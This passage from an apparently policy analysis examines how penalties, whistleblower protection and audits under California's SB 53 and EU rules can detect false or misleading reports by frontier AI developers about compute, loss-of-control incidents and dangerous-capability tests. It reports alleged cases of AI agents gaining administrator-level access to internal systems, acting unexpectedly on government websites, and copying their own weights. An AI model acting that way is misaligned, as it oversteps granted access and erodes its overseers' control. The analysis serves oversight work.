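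An outright lie would be risky because so many records exist elsewhere. The most likely fault is a convenient way of counting. An engineer may think the total is 1.2 × 10^26 while a lawyer has a written argument for 9 × 10^25, without either of them lying.

### The incident count

The second company, a large frontier developer, reports that it lost control of its agents 12 times last year, but it searched only 30 percent of its test runs. If incidents were equally common in the rest, there were about 40 in total. If it had searched 60 percent, it would have found about 24 and looked twice as dangerous as an otherwise identical rival that searched 30 percent.

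The developer can truthfully write "we found 12 incidents", but "there were 12 incidents" is probably false. Even the first statement misleads readers if the developer doesn't say how much it searched. The catastrophic-risk rule in SB 53 may cover either statement, but only if the incidents are relevant to the risk of a catastrophe. The Unfair Competition Law applies if the public was likely to be deceived, and the EU's Article 101 applies if the Commission formally asked for the number.

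If none of the 12 incidents hurt anyone, the developer probably had no duty to report them to California. The EU's duty is wider because the Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks or a model copying its own weights to another computer. So a developer could truthfully report no incidents to California and several to the Commission.

OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) puts the number of publicly disclosed incidents at 27. The difference suggests that an official with legal powers can get a fuller answer than the public can, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI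 lied, since the two counts may use different definitions or cover different periods.

Some incidents come to light only when a company reviews its models' past behaviour. After such a review, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Other incidents have no outside victim who could report them. The California Attorney General alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. The developer may hold the only records of such an event.

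Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office doesn't have to review reports from the public. From January 2027 it must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymised and will combine different companies' incidents, so readers can't use it to check one developer's count.

A low count may spare the developer an official inquiry or a pause in training. Security staff would know about the 12 incidents and perhaps about others that a manager decided not to count. Nobody would know about incidents in the runs the developer never searched, but the monitoring team would know that it hadn't searched them. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A researcher who knows of such a gap can report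 it without knowing of any incident. If the company's framework promised the monitoring, she would be reporting a violation of SB 53.

The likeliest fault here is omission, and a larger fine for knowingly leaving out incidents would do little about those nobody has looked for.

### The test result

The third developer, also large, tests whether its new model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The model fails all 50 attempts on a practice network. The developer reports that the model is below the danger threshold in its framework, and everyone who worked on the test believes the report.

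The result could be luck. If attempts are independent and the model succeeds in 5 percent of them, it would still fail 50 times in a row about 8 percent of the time. An attacker who ran it 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. So a company could accurately report that the model failed every time and still be badly wrong to conclude that it was safe.

The test could also be too weak. Perhaps the developer gave the model an hour and basic tools, while a real attacker would give it a week and better ones. According to the state's account, cited by the Associated Press, research that OpenAI published in autumn 2026 found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A test that was good enough for last year's model may therefore be too weak for this year's.

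Both of SB 53's false-statement rules could apply, because the claim concerns the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack and compliance with the framework. The good-faith exception would probably protect the developer if testing with 50 attempts and basic tools was normal practice, but protection would be much less likely if staff had warned in writing that the test was inadequate. The federal law against knowingly false statements would not apply to an honest mistake.

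The gain is probably the largest of the three, since a bad result could delay a launch and cost the company perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. The company can avoid that loss without lying, by stopping its tests once it has a reassuring result.

The evaluation team would know how it ran the test, and its transcripts, prompts and scores would be on file. If the developer redacts part of the published report, SB 53 requires it to keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later. But the complete file would show only that the model failed 50 times, so it would not help an employee who suspects that better tools would change the result.

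If the true success rate is 5 percent and the first result was luck, an auditor who repeated the same 50 attempts would have a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one success. If the tools were too basic, the attempts would fail again and give the same reassurance. In that case the auditor would have to design a harder test, and auditors may disagree about how hard it should be. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that outside evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

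The likeliest fault is therefore an honest error. It is also the hardest of the three to find in the company's records.

### Combining insiders and audits

Suppose, for illustration, that insiders have a 15 percent chance of revealing a false report, an audit has a 40 percent chance of detecting it, and every discovery leads to a sanction. If the two checks are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.85 × 0.60, or 51 percent, so the chance of detection and a sanction is 49 percent.

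Adding insiders to the audit raises the chance of detection by nine percentage points instead of 15, because the audit would have caught some of the same falsehoods. To deter a false report, the sanction must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection.

| Means of detection | Chance of detection | Sanction needed for a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 15% | $67 million |
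| Audit only | 40% | $25 million |
| Both, independent | 49% | $20 million |
| Both, if insiders catch only what the audit would catch | 40% | $25 million |
| Both, if they never catch the same falsehood | 55% | $18 million |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would deter a single falsehood worth up to $150,000 to the company if only insiders could expose it. Adding audits raises that figure to $490,000, which is still far less than the company would gain by avoiding a delayed launch.

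Detection by insiders and detection by audits are unlikely to be independent, because a company that hides a lie well hides it from both. Suppose half of all false reports are well hidden, with a 5 percent chance of detection by insiders and a 10 percent chance by an audit. For the other half, the chances are 25 and 70 percent. The averages are still 15 and 40 percent, and overall detection is 46 percent, only slightly below the 49 percent expected if the two were independent. But the companies that hide their lies well, which officials should worry about most, face a chance of just 14.5 percent, far below the average. Deterring one of them from a lie worth $10 million would take a sanction of $69 million.

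If the error is honest, insiders have nothing to disclose, so the probability of detection drops to the audit's 40 percent. The deterrence condition doesn't apply either, because the company never decided to deceive anyone. The figure will be corrected only if somebody finds the mistake and fixes it.

The value of whistleblowers therefore depends on how many wrong figures are lies, which nobody knows. If 90 of every 100 wrong figures are honest errors and 10 are lies, insiders alone would expose one or two, an audit 40, and both together 41. If 90 are lies, insiders would expose about 14 and both together 48. These estimates overstate what audits would find, because they assume audits catch honest errors as easily as lies. An audit that only repeated the hacking test with the same basic tools would find almost nothing.

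### What each means of enforcement catches

| How the figure is wrong | Penalties | Insiders | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate lie | Deter it if the sanction is large enough for the chance of detection | Can expose it if they know and speak | Can find it if honest records survive |
| True but misleading statement | Apply under SB 53 and, for answers to the Commission, under EU law; federal law is less clear | Can supply the results the company left out | Can find it by reading all the results |
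| Omitted incident | Apply if the law required disclosure or the omission made a statement misleading | Can report incidents they saw, or a failure to look | Can find it in complete transcripts |
| Honest error | Little effect if the company was careful; some pressure to check if it was not | Can report that nobody checked | Good at finding missing data and wrong sums; weaker on poor tests |
| Convenient definition | Little effect if the company states its definition openly | Can explain why the company chose it | Can recalculate with another definition |

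### Why penalties and whistleblowers might be enough

Penalties and whistleblower protection can start as soon as a law takes effect. California has had both since January 2026, while Illinois's first required audits are due in 2028. Penalties and whistleblower protection also cost the public little until somebody brings a case, and unlike an annual audit, they apply all year.

A developer can hire a lenient auditor, but it cannot choose which employees will report a false figure. If 30 people know that a figure is false and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 45 percent, slightly better than the audit in the earlier calculation. With only six people, it is 11 percent. These numbers are probably too high, because colleagues influence one another and often own shares in the company. But a company that lies has to keep everyone who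 knows quiet for years, including people it later dismisses.

A lenient audit can also weaken the penalties. Under SB 53, a developer could present the auditor's approval as evidence that its false statement was reasonable. Without the audit, it would have to defend its own checks.

Supporters of this approach could add that penalties let companies find the cheapest way to be accurate. If the fine for a careless mistake is large enough, a developer will pay for outside checks when they are worth the money, and lawmakers don't have to decide what an audit should include. This is a good argument for compute figures, which have a correct value that the company can check, but it depends on much larger fines than SB 53 allows.

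### Why they might not be enough

Penalties and whistleblowers would do almost nothing about an honest mistake like the one in the hacking test. That mistake might be the most dangerous of the three errors, since people would release the model believing it was safe.

Companies may also be able to influence their employees more than the calculation above allows. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, an allegation that no court has tested. If a developer's pressure cut each employee's chance of reporting a lie from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one of 30 employees would report it would fall from 45 percent to 14 percent.

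The silence of insiders is also weak evidence that a figure is right. Suppose 10 of every 100 figures are false and insiders expose 15 percent of the false ones. If nobody has come forward about a particular figure, the chance that it is false falls only from 10 percent to 8.6 percent. A clean audit lowers the same 10 percent to about 6 percent if the audit catches 40 percent of false figures, and to about 1 percent if it catches 90 percent. An official who has to rely on the figure this month gets much more help from a thorough audit than from the threat of a fine, but a superficial audit should give little reassurance.

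### How the three support one another

An audit can get information from employees who would never contact the authorities. Suppose insiders expose 15 of every 100 false reports on their own. In another 20 cases, an employee would stay silent but would answer an auditor's direct question honestly, which raises the audit's chance of success from 40 to 80 percent. In the remaining 65 cases, the chance stays at 40 percent. Together, insiders and auditors then detect 57 percent of false reports, more than if they worked independently. For the incident count, a single answer such as "we never searched the other runs" could save an auditor weeks.

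The special protection in SB 53, California's law, does not cover reports to an outside auditor. A cautious employee might tell the Attorney General first, and the auditor may then never hear of it. Lawmakers who want auditors to benefit from what employees know could protect reports to auditors too.

Penalties make it riskier to lie to auditors. SB 53's false-statement rules should cover a developer that falsely tells an auditor it ran every test its framework required, but they probably would not cover a false compute log. A separate penalty for deceiving auditors, like the one in the FRONTIER Act bill, would cover the false log too.

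Auditors can in turn make penalties easier to enforce. Suppose an auditor tells the third developer in March that its hacking test used tools that were too basic. If the company repeats in April that the model is below the danger threshold, without having run a better test or given a good answer to the criticism, it can hardly claim it didn't know about the problem. An employee who has seen the auditor's warning would also have much stronger evidence to report than her own doubts.
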